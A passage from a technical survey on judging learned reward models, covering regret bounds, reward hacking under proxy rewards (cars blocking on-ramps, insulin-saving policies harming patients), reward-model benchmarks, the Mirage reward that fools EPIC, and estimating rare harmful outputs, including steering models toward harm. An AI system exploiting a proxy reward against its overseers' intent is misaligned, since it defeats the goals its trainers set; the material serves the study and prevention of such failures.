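A low error can guarantee good behaviour if the policy stays close enough to the test data. Let ε be the average size of the candidate's errors on the test distribution, and suppose a policy makes no response more than K times as likely as the test distribution does. The candidate's average error on that policy's responses is then at most Kε. Among all such policies, the candidate can undervalue the one with the highest target reward by at most Kε and overvalue the one with the highest candidate reward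 by at most Kε, so choosing the second policy gives a regret of at most 2Kε. EPIC's regret bound uses K in the same way.

If the test distribution gives every response some probability, a low enough error guarantees low regret. When the rarest response has probability p, no policy can make any response more than 1/p times as likely as it is under the test distribution, so the regret is at most 2ε/p, where ε is the average error. With ten equally likely responses, an average error of 0.005 means the regret is at most 0.1.

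For language, a "low enough" error can be too small for any test set to establish. If each word-piece in a 100-piece response has a one-in-two chance of following the last, the whole response has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Keeping the regret below 0.1 by this argument would then take an average error of about 4 × 10⁻³².

No fixed error level is safe for every distribution. Suppose target rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average error is only 0.001. If every other score is exact, one response with a probability of 1 in 2,000 could have an error of 2. If the target gives that response 0, the candidate gives it 2, more than any other response can get. The best policy under the candidate then always produces that response and gets the lowest possible return under the target. Halving the permitted error doesn't help, because a response half as common could also have an error of 2. Responses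 this rare are easy to find, since almost every particular response to a prompt is rare.

STARC's regret bounds avoid this problem because they cover everything a policy could do in the environment, but they require a target reward function that can be queried and a finite set of states and actions. For a reward model known only from a sample of comparisons, any guarantee must include a limit on how far the policy moves.

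### Correlated until someone optimises

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build such a limit into their definition of reward hacking. They argue that people who write or learn a reward have some ordinary range of behaviour in mind, and that the reward makes sense within that range. They represent this behaviour with a base policy, which for a chatbot is the language model before reinforcement learning.

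A candidate counts as a reasonable proxy if its rewards have a correlation r above zero with the target's, over the states and actions that the base policy visits. This definition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount on behaviour the base policy never shows, whereas hardly any candidate can meet a requirement that they never contradict each other. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the candidate gets a lower return under the target than the base policy does.

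One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars drive among many human ones. The target reward function favours low total commuting time, and the candidate favours high average speed. When the automated cars drive roughly as people do, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But cars trained on average speed learn to block the on-ramps. This raises the average because traffic on the motorway moves freely, while drivers stuck behind the blocking cars wait indefinitely.

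Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a policy π improves on the base policy π₀:

(G(π) − G(π₀)) / σ ≥ (1/r) × [ (Ĝ(π) − Ĝ(π₀)) / σ̂ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

G and Ĝ are the returns under the target and the candidate, rescaled to the size of a single reward, and σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much π's visits to state-action pairs differ from π₀'s. It is the average, over π's visits, of the ratio of each pair's frequency under π to its frequency under π₀, minus 1. The bound applies only if π₀ sometimes visits every state-action pair that π visits.

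In best-of-n sampling, the square-root term can outgrow the rise in the candidate's score as n increases. With continuous scores, the χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Suppose the candidate's scores follow a normal distribution and their correlation with the target is 0.9. Choosing the best of 4 raises the candidate's score by 1.03 standard deviations, and the square-root term is 0.49, so the target reward must rise by at least 0.59 standard deviations. For the best of 16, the guaranteed rise is 0.66. For the best of 100, the candidate's score rises by 2.51 but the square-root term is 3.06, so the bound falls to −0.61 and no longer rules out a loss.

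If the candidate's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, the best of 100 responses would gain 2.26 standard deviations under the target. A correlation of 0.9 is compatible with that gain and, as far as the theorem shows, with the loss. The outcome depends on the candidate's errors among the highest-scoring responses, and those errors have little effect on an average over ordinary behaviour.

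### What a penalty for drifting repairs

Based on the theorem, Laidlaw and colleagues trained on the candidate's reward minus a penalty that grows with χ². In five settings, they compared this with the KL penalty on action probabilities that chatbot training normally uses. In the chatbot setting, the target was a large reward model and the candidate was a smaller one. In the tomato-watering grid, the candidate also rewarded the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where it sees every plant as watered.

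The table shows the median target reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength the team tried. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose rows are in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | Candidate, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
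| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | n/a |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

All five candidates correlated with their targets under the base policy, but each led to reward hacking when there was no penalty. With the χ² penalty, every policy improved on the base policy.

The usual KL penalty helped little in the glucose-control and pandemic-response tasks. In the glucose task, the candidate reward prioritizes saving money on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose gradually drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on changes in actions therefore stays small, while a penalty on changes in visited states grows as the glucose drifts. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that answers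 one prompt at a time, because it has no later states to drift into. They differ for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

The form of the penalty matters even for a single response. If a response becomes 100 times as likely, it counts as ln 100, about 4.6, in the KL average and as 99 in the χ² average. The KL penalty therefore does little to stop the policy from favouring a rare response that the candidate greatly overvalues. If 1% of responses score 10 points above the rest and the penalty's strength β is 1, the best policy under the KL penalty raises their share to 99.6%. Raising β to 10 limits their share to 2.7%, but then a real improvement of one point makes a response only about 11% more likely.

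Any such penalty can limit improvement. In the pandemic task, the χ² version prevented reward hacking but achieved only about a tenth of the improvement from training on the target reward, because it kept the policy close to mediocre behaviour. The team could also choose the best penalty strength because they could measure the target reward. The strength recommended in the theorem is σ̂√(1 − r²), but estimating r also requires querying the target.

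### Ten reward models, each in turn the target

Measuring how well accuracy predicts behaviour in practice takes experiments, and the target is again the obstacle. Wen and colleagues got around it by training ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, each on data with a different share of the labels flipped. They used each reward model in turn as the target and the other nine as candidates, which gave 90 pairs.

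They measured each candidate's accuracy on prompts and responses from RewardBench, a widely used set of ready-made comparisons. They then optimised the same language model separately against the candidate and the target, and calculated what fraction of the target-trained policy's improvement the candidate-trained policy achieved. This fraction had a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which they ran without a KL penalty.

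Wen and colleagues call this relationship weak, which seems harsh for a correlation of 0.75. But candidates with similar accuracy often led to quite different results, and those are the candidates a tester most needs to tell apart. The correlations may also overstate how well accuracy predicts results, because the ten reward models differed mainly in how much random noise their training labels contained, while reward models in use also differ in their data, size and starting model.

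If a candidate's score were the target reward plus independent normal noise, its accuracy would determine how much the target reward rises with the score. Each extra point of score would bring, on average, about 0.1 points of target reward at 60% accuracy, 0.5 at 75% and 0.9 at 90%. The target reward would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. Wen and colleagues saw roughly this pattern with one reward model as the target. With another, the accuracies were similar, but the target reward fell under nearly every candidate as optimisation went on. The errors in that case must have been concentrated among high-scoring responses, as in the example of the overvalued 1%.

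The choice of test pairs somewhat affected how well accuracy predicted results. For best-of-n sampling, accuracy predicted results best when the pairs compared middling responses with poor ones. For PPO, it predicted them best when the pairs compared good responses with middling ones, presumably because PPO moves the policy further, which makes the order among good responses matter more. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation between accuracy and results only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Accuracy on mathematics prompts predicted mathematics results fairly well for best-of-n (0.61) but hardly at all for PPO (0.15).

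### Benchmark leaders as teachers

Another problem with public benchmarks is that developers can tune their reward models to them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores had become associated with worse results after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a chatbot on a reward model.

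*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In most of the test, a reward model must score the one correct response out of four highest, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark.

In one study, a language model wrote 16 responses to each of a large set of test questions, and 113 reward models were used to choose among them. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. This is strong evidence from a large sample, but the two tasks are very similar because the benchmark also involves picking the best response, in its case from four.

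The results were different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model with PPO, and averaged its scores on nine tasks. The average was 54.1 before training. Reward models with low benchmark scores led to poorer results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the average to about 60, provided they matched the language model in origin and training prompts.

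Results dropped sharply when the reward model had started from a different version of the language model than the one in training. Some of these reward models had among the highest benchmark scores, yet they often failed to improve the language model at all. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap, and other benchmarks didn't reveal the problem either. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 17 runs and one starting model, but it means that a public leaderboard can't identify the best reward model for a particular language model.

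Part of the explanation may be that training is slow when the likely responses all get nearly the same score, as Razin and colleagues showed. They proved that the minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum ten times as long. Since the variance depends on which responses are likely, a reward model that separates one language model's responses well can barely separate another's.

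Researchers tested four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, on several language models. The reward model that produced the most improvement differed between language models. The one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance in the rewards it gave. Policies trained on it raised that reward the most, but the gain didn't carry over to the target reward. High variance speeds up learning whether or not the reward model matches the target.

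They also trained five reward models on data with different shares of comparisons between the language model's own responses. The one trained only on such comparisons correctly ordered 66% of pairs of the language model's own responses and 63% of ready-made pairs from other models. The one trained only on ready-made pairs correctly ordered 59% and 76% respectively, so it would score 13 points higher on a conventional benchmark. But its scores for the language model's responses had half the variance of the first reward model's, and Razin and colleagues found that language models learned poorly from reward models of this kind, which also tended to cause reward hacking.

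Across a handful of reward models, improvement under the target after one pass through the training data correlated at −0.51 with accuracy on ready-made pairs, 0.83 with variance, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The correlation with accuracy is negative partly because of the experiment's design, which included the perfectly accurate model with artificially narrow gaps.

Wen and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because accuracy on responses from the language model being trained wasn't consistently a better predictor. Label noise probably made their reward models worse on all kinds of responses, so any test set would show the damage. Razin and colleagues' reward models were accurate on different kinds of responses, so the choice of test responses mattered much more.

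### Ranking whole trajectories

For robots and game players, a person can rank trajectories instead of responses. Muslimani and colleagues call their score for such a ranking the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). Let P be the number of pairs that the person's ranking and the candidate's returns put in the same order, and Q the number they put in opposite orders. X counts pairs that only the candidate ties, and Y counts pairs that only the person ties. Then

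TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete reversal. If there are no ties, it equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so it misses whatever accuracy misses.

In the driving example, the candidate ranks a policy that crashes one time in ten above staying parked, and a person would rank them the other way round. Adding a safe trip and a certain crash gives four options, which form six pairs. The candidate orders five of them as a person would, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. But if the tester leaves out the policy that sometimes crashes, the three remaining pairs all agree and TAC is 1. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend ranking trajectories that show clearly different behaviour, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards. Each pair should also share a starting state, or a distribution of starting states, so that shaping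 can't affect the score.

In the TAC study, where practitioners chose between two rewards, 55% of participants did no better than chance without TAC, although three chose correctly every time. Participants took an average of 661 seconds without TAC and 334 with it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The measured time also excludes the work of ranking the trajectories.

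Designing a reward is harder than picking one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each, so this time the preferences came from a person rather than the task's own metric. Participants saw 15 of these pairs and the return their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the TAC score.

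Agents trained on the rewards from those six participants landed on the pad in 63% of landings, compared with 20% for the other five. Both groups could have counted the agreements themselves, so seeing the score as a single number seems to have helped. But the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points and the one-sided p-value is 0.042, so the evidence for an effect of that size is weak. The work was still laborious. Participants made 44 adjustments on average with the score and 50 without it.

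The same paper also trains reward models to maximise a smooth version of TAC. On three simulated tasks, these models matched or outperformed reward models trained with the usual Bradley–Terry method. A reward model trained this way needs to be evaluated on new trajectories, because a high TAC on the training trajectories shows only that the training worked.

### What accuracy is good for

Accuracy is most informative when a reward model only has to choose among a few responses from a known language model. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores. If the reward model is imperfect, n limits the harm it can do, because no response can become more than n times as likely as before. The correlation of 0.87 in Malik and colleagues' experiment supports using accuracy this way.

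For reinforcement learning, accuracy is more useful for ruling out bad reward models than for ranking good ones. Malik and colleagues describe a decent score as necessary but not sufficient for strong training. They advise teams to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own language model rather than download the reward model. Accuracy matters more as training goes on. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, more accurate reward models typically reached a given level of target reward with less drift from the starting policy, while long training on an imperfect reward model could make the target reward level off early or fall.

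An average over many kinds of prompt can hide a weakness that optimisation will exploit. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic scores, which emphasise a reward model's failures, are a better indicator of performance after training than averages are. Averages are still common, however. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports accuracy at picking the best of four responses on RewardBench 2. It omits the only part of the benchmark that checks the gaps between scores, because that part has several equally correct answers and doesn't fit the best-of-four format.

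A team training its own chatbot can learn more by repeating the measurement partway through training. It can sample new responses from the current policy, ask people to compare them, and recalculate the reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores. A fall in accuracy means the policy has reached responses that the reward model misjudges more often, and a very low variance means further training will achieve little.

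## Differences confined to rare states

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward function specifically to defeat EPIC. It equals the target reward in the PointMaze environment except near one spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The spot is far from the agent's starting point and on the other side of the wall, so an agent that moves at random rarely gets there. An expert that heads straight for the goal is even less likely to pass it.

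When Gleave and colleagues took coverage from random actions, Mirage's EPIC distance from the target was 0.017, less than half that of the best learned reward (0.036). With expert coverage it was 0.00005, the same as their estimate of the target's distance from itself. Yet policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 to −5.6 for policies trained on the target or on either of the two good learned rewards. Coverage from a mixture of random and expert actions revealed the difference, giving a distance of 0.397.

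### A large error on a rare event

A simple case shows why the distance can be so small. Suppose an agent makes one choice from one starting state, and the target reward has a variance of 1 over the coverage distribution. The candidate equals the target except during a rare event, which has probability p and is uncorrelated with the target. During that event, the candidate is too high by h.

The covariance between the two rewards is then 1, and the variance of the candidate is 1 + h²p(1 − p), or about 1 + h²p. Their correlation is

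ρ ≈ 1/√(1 + h²p) ≈ 1 − h²p/2,

where the last step needs h²p to be small. Putting this into the Pearson distance gives

D = √((1 − ρ)/2) ≈ h√p/2.

If h is 10 and p is 0.0001, the distance is 0.05, slightly less than the 0.057 of the comparison reward in PointMaze, which produced near-expert policies. An agent trained to the optimum on this candidate will seek out the event every time, unless some ordinary choice has a target reward more than 10 above average. Since the event is uncorrelated with the target, its target reward is average, and the agent does no better than by choosing at random. If the event's target reward were three standard deviations below average, the agent would do much worse, but the distance would still be 0.05.

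Making the event a hundred times rarer in the coverage distribution divides the distance by ten but leaves the agent's best plan unchanged. This is because the distance weights each error by how often it occurs in that distribution, while an optimised policy goes wherever the candidate reward function gives the most reward.

EPIC's canonicalisation doesn't help to expose such an error either. Gleave and colleagues prove that if a reward is wrong by λ on the step from x to x′ with action u, the adjustment that canonicalisation makes to any step changes by at most

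λ(1 + γP(x))P(u)P(x′),

where P gives the probabilities of the states and actions used in the averages. If λ is 10, the agent has four equally likely actions and both states have a probability of 0.0001, this is about 0.00025. The error barely affects the canonical value of any other step, so a sample has to include the faulty step itself.

### What a sample is likely to miss

When two rewards differ only on a rare event, the estimated distance between them can easily vary quite a lot from one sample to the next. If the event has probability 0.0001 at each step, the probability that it never appears in a sample of 10,000 steps is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, and the estimated distance is then zero. There is also a 37% chance that the event appears once, which gives an estimate of about 0.05, and an 18% chance that it appears twice, which gives about 0.07.

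A tester needs about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when np is about 3. By the same rule, if an event never appears in 10,000 independent samples, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that its probability is below 0.0003. With h = 10, an estimated distance of zero is therefore compatible with a true distance of almost 0.09.

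The table uses h = 10. In EPIC's regret bound, the factor K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the optimal policies.

| Probability of the event | Distance | Chance that 10,000 samples miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it | Smallest possible K | K × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.15 | under 0.01% | 3,000 | 1,000 | 150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 37% | 30,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
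| 1 in 1 million | 0.005 | 99% | 3 million | 1 million | 5,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0005 | 99.99% | 300 million | 100 million | 50,000 |

Sampling error was large in the Mirage experiment too. The figure of 0.017 is an average over 30 repetitions of 32,768 samples each. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0035 to 0.0352, presumably because some repetitions included more steps near the mirage than others. For the four learned rewards, the intervals were within 1% of the average.

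More samples wouldn't have corrected the ranking, however, because the top of Mirage's interval (0.0352) is below the bottom of the best learned reward's interval (0.0355). A larger sample would most likely have given a more precise number that was still too small to cause concern.

### Why the regret bound doesn't help

EPIC's bound on regret is proportional to K times the distance. If the optimal policy for the candidate always seeks out the event, K must be at least 1/p to make up for how rarely the coverage distribution includes it. The product of K and the distance is then at least

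(1/p) × h√p/2 = h/(2√p),

which grows as the event gets rarer. For p = 0.0001 it is 500. After multiplying by the bound's constant of 16, the guarantee is only that regret won't exceed 8,000 standard deviations of the target reward.

The bound still holds, but a tester may not realise how weak it is. K depends on what the candidate's optimal policy does, and a tester who has never seen the event doesn't know that this policy seeks it out. If the tester assumes that optimal behaviour resembles the sample, they will use a K that is far too small and may trust a guarantee that doesn't apply.

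### Comparing coverage distributions

Gleave and colleagues also computed EPIC distances with four deliberately poor coverage distributions. The first shuffled the states, actions and next states from random rollouts, which joins states that the agent can't move between. The second drew the components of states from a normal distribution. The third confined a random agent to a small square that didn't contain the goal, and the fourth used a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal.

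| Coverage | Reward labels | Comparisons | AIRL, states only | AIRL, states and actions | Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.036 | 0.069 | 0.572 | 0.776 | 0.017 |
| Expert | 0.034 | 0.100 | 0.520 | 0.930 | 0.00005 |
| Mixture | 0.026 | 0.057 | 0.404 | 0.894 | 0.397 |
| Shuffled steps | 0.128 | 0.147 | 0.573 | 0.771 | 0.042 |
| Made-up states | 0.398 | 0.433 | 0.541 | 0.628 | 0.00006 |
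| Small square | 0.705 | 0.463 | 0.713 | 0.558 | 0.00003 |
| Wrong corner | 0.206 | 0.349 | 0.710 | 0.669 | 0.00005 |

Mirage appears closest to the target in every row except the mixture. The learned rewards are easier to judge because their errors are spread over many steps, so most kinds of coverage include some of those errors. The paper reports that the ranking of the learned rewards changed under only one of the four poor distributions, but in its figures the two AIRL rewards swap places under two of them, the small square and the wrong-corner rollouts.

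Coverage that is too narrow can also make a good reward look bad. In the small square, the distance for the reward fitted to labels is 0.705, about the distance expected for an unrelated reward. The square is 0.09 wide and the goal is 0.5 away, so the target probably varies little inside it, and the correlation mostly reflects small errors in the learned reward. When coverage is too broad, as with made-up states, the gap between good and bad rewards shrinks because much of the sample consists of steps that never happen.

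The mixture switched between random and expert actions with a probability of 0.05 at each time step, so each stretch lasted about 20 steps on average. The expert stretches often took the agent around the wall, and the random ones then took it off the direct path. This worked well for Mirage, but the result depended on where the mirage was. The mixture, too, could have missed a spot that was hard to reach from both the starting point and the expert's path.

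Nyanhongo and colleagues distinguish steps that are missing from the data because of limited sampling from those missing because the environment doesn't allow them. Collecting more rollouts helps only with the first kind. The two look the same in a fixed record of an agent's behaviour. A tester can safely ignore an impossible step if the environment won't change, but an optimised policy may spend all its time on steps that are merely rare.

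### Training and comparing in turns

The regret bound is tightest when the coverage distribution resembles the steps taken by two policies, one optimal for the target reward and one optimal for the candidate. Expert demonstrations, when available, can represent the target's optimal policy. The candidate's optimal policy would find the mirage, a rarely visited state that the candidate wrongly gives a high reward.

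Including even a small share of the candidate's optimal policy in the coverage makes the difference much easier to detect. Suppose 10% of the coverage in the one-step example comes from a policy trained on the candidate, which always seeks out the event. K for that policy is then at most 10 instead of 10,000. If the target varies as much during the event as it does elsewhere, the distance rises from 0.05 to about 0.58.

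Finding the candidate's optimal policy requires training a policy on the candidate, which the distance was meant to avoid. Gleave and colleagues note that computing the two optimal policies is often intractable, partly because the tester may not know the deployment environment.

Alternating between comparison and training partly solves this problem. The tester first computes the distance with broad coverage and discards clearly bad candidates. They then train a policy on a surviving candidate, add the policy's steps to the coverage distribution and recompute the distance. If the distance rises sharply, they correct the candidate using the target's values on the new steps and repeat. This limits training to candidates that pass the first comparison. The policy can perform poorly under the target as long as it reaches the steps that the candidate rewards too highly.

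A single round would probably have caught Mirage, since policies trained on it had a far lower average return over nine training runs than policies trained on the target. Comparing the two rewards on the policy's steps also helps identify the cause of bad behavior, which watching the policy alone doesn't. If the policy behaves badly and the rewards disagree on its steps, the candidate is wrong, whereas if they agree, the problem is probably in training.

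This only partly solves the problem, because each round can reveal only the faults that training finds. If a candidate reward is 10 too high in one state and 8 too high in another, the first policy will usually go to the state with the larger error, and the second fault may not appear until the first is fixed. A run that explores poorly might find neither. McKinney and colleagues' grid experiment showed that a new agent can find a spurious peak that the original agent never visited in a learned reward, so training several policies from different starting points is worthwhile.

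Each round also requires more queries to the target, which takes a lot of human effort if the target is human judgment. In some settings, training a policy on a doubtful reward isn't safe. Nyanhongo and colleagues give healthcare and autonomous vehicles as examples, where this approach would need a good simulator.

### Importance sampling

A tester who already suspects a particular kind of failure in a language model can use one of several methods to estimate its probability without waiting for it to happen. The failure can be any yes-or-no property that a computer can check, so in principle it could be a reward model scoring a response more than 5 points higher than a trusted second model does.

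Importance sampling draws examples from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which the event is more common. It then weights each example to correct for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of example x and q(x) is its probability under the proposal, the estimate from n examples is

(1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] I(xᵢ),

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if the event occurs in example xᵢ and 0 if it doesn't.

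Suppose the event has a probability of 0.0001, and the proposal raises this to 0.5 without changing the relative probabilities of the different ways it can happen. Each occurrence then has a weight of 0.0002. A sample of 100 will contain about 50 occurrences and give an estimate with a relative standard error of 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about a million examples to be as precise.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, as long as the proposal gives some probability to every example in which the event can occur. But a single run can still be far off. Suppose half the event's probability comes from a second kind of failure, which the proposal produces only once in a million examples. Each example of that failure would have a weight of 50. Nearly every run of 100 examples would miss it and give about half the true probability, while one run in 10,000 would give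 an estimate thousands of times too high.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply this method to whole responses. They first showed why a few samples per prompt aren't enough. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this test, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

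Their proposal is an unsafe version of the model under test. They add a vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to make harmful responses more likely. To keep the proposal close to the original, they blend the two models' probabilities and can switch back to the original after the first few word-pieces. The blending also ensures that the proposal can produce anything the original can. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling. They could estimate probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 samples.

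This is a much smaller gain than in the ideal example, because a real proposal doesn't reproduce the original mix of harmful responses. The evidence also covers only events that ordinary sampling can find. The reference estimates for the harmful requests used 10,000 samples each, and an event with probability 0.00001 would be missing from 90% of such sets. An automatic judge decides which responses count as harmful, so its errors also affect the estimates. If it wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, an estimate of 0.0001 could consist entirely of false alarms.

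Small changes to the prompt can also invalidate an estimate. Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

### Estimating without finding an example

Importance sampling fails if the proposal never produces the event. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared it with methods that don't need to find an example of the event. They tested language models with one, two and four layers, tiny by current standards, on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. The event was a particular word-piece being the model's most probable next one.

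"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested its methods on events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, using about 4.3 billion random inputs to estimate the true probabilities. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually have missed the event and given an estimate of zero.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. One raises the probability of sampling tokens that individually make the output more likely. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can also find tokens that have this effect only in combination. The first did better on smaller models and the second on larger ones.

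The main alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each of the model's activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and QLD counts how many of them would produce the rare output. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. If the first part is extreme only when the second is moderate, QLD will still pair extreme values with each other and count combinations that never occur.

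Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat a simpler extrapolation based on a normal distribution, which was barely better than always guessing the same value. But many of the raw estimates were zero, and the scoring rule was undefined for zeros, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice.

They also describe a case where searching for examples can't work. Suppose a model computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output. Importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero, but treating the output as random would give a good estimate.

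Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused the same models and inputs with a scoring rule that allows zeros. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events and that QLD's estimates were too high, especially for those events.

GA-AMLS uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations and scores each by how close it is to producing the output. It keeps the best ones, copies them and moves the copies at random, without letting any score fall below the current threshold. Then it raises the threshold and repeats. If one in ten activations passes at each of six thresholds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

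The best method depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both errors about equally, GA-AMLS beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking a reward for dangerous faults would usually prefer that bias.

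GA-AMLS draws activations from a fitted distribution, and some of these activations may not correspond to any real input. The true probabilities of the rarest events are also uncertain, because an event with a one-in-a-billion chance appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a standard error of about 48%. The results cover only single word-pieces from very small models, so it is unclear whether the method would work for full responses from a modern chatbot.

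### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

After release, a model receives far more prompts than anyone could test, and a developer may want to know how risky the worst of them will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this risk from a small set of test prompts. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour, and extrapolate from the ten highest values.

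The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assumes that among the riskiest prompts this score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Every tenfold increase in prompts therefore multiplies −ln p for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. Applying the same factor again gives 6.1 for 10,000 prompts and 4.1 for 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%.

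Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from a simpler method that fitted a distribution to all the prompts were too low 72% of the time.

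But some forecasts were badly wrong. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Each forecast relies on only ten prompts, so it can change a lot with the choice of test set.

The method also assumes that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which would not hold if people learned from failed attempts and adjusted their prompts. Finally, the method assumes that the trend among the riskiest test prompts continues, so it can forecast a serious failure only if milder versions of that failure appear in the test set.

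Mirage equals the target exactly outside the region around the mirage, so a sample from elsewhere contains no small errors to extrapolate from. Multilevel splitting would have the same problem if it scored states by how much the two rewards differ, because a state just outside the region would score the same as one on the far side of the maze. A tester would have to search for the fault another way, such as by following the candidate's own reward, as policy training does.

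### What the probability is good for

Knowing p exactly wouldn't increase the distance. In the one-step example, a tester who knew that p was 0.0001 would still get a distance of 0.05. But the tester can use the estimate of p to judge how much optimisation is safe. Choosing the best of 100 responses makes no response more than 100 times as likely, so an event of probability 0.0001 would affect at most 1% of the chosen responses. Reinforcement learning without a strong penalty for drifting has no such limit.

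## Searching for inputs on which a learned reward is wrong

Training moves a policy towards whatever its reward model overvalues, even if such responses were rare in the test data. A tester who wants to know about these faults beforehand has to search for them. For a chatbot, that means finding a prompt x and two responses y and y′ such that

r̂(x, y) > r̂(x, y′) but r(x, y) < r(x, y′),

where r̂ is the candidate reward and r is the target. An input sought out in this way is an adversarial test case. The tester wants to find many different faults while asking for few target judgements, because each one usually means paying a person to compare two responses.

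The search involves proposing inputs and establishing which response is really better. Computers can propose the inputs, and a good method for doing so greatly reduces the number of response pairs people have to judge. If one random pair in 10,000 exposes a fault, people have to judge 10,000 pairs on average to find one, but only two if a search raises the share to one in two.

A good proposer also makes the judgements easier to trust. If graders pick the wrong response 2% of the time, they will report about 200 nonexistent faults when given 10,000 random pairs that contain one real fault, but only about one nonexistent fault when given 100 pairs of which half are real faults.

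Even so, establishing the right answer is usually the bottleneck. A computer can propose far more cases than a team can judge, and a response that misleads a reward model may mislead a human grader for the same reason. Each method below therefore has a way to get the right answer without asking a person every time.

### Failure-directed search in simulators

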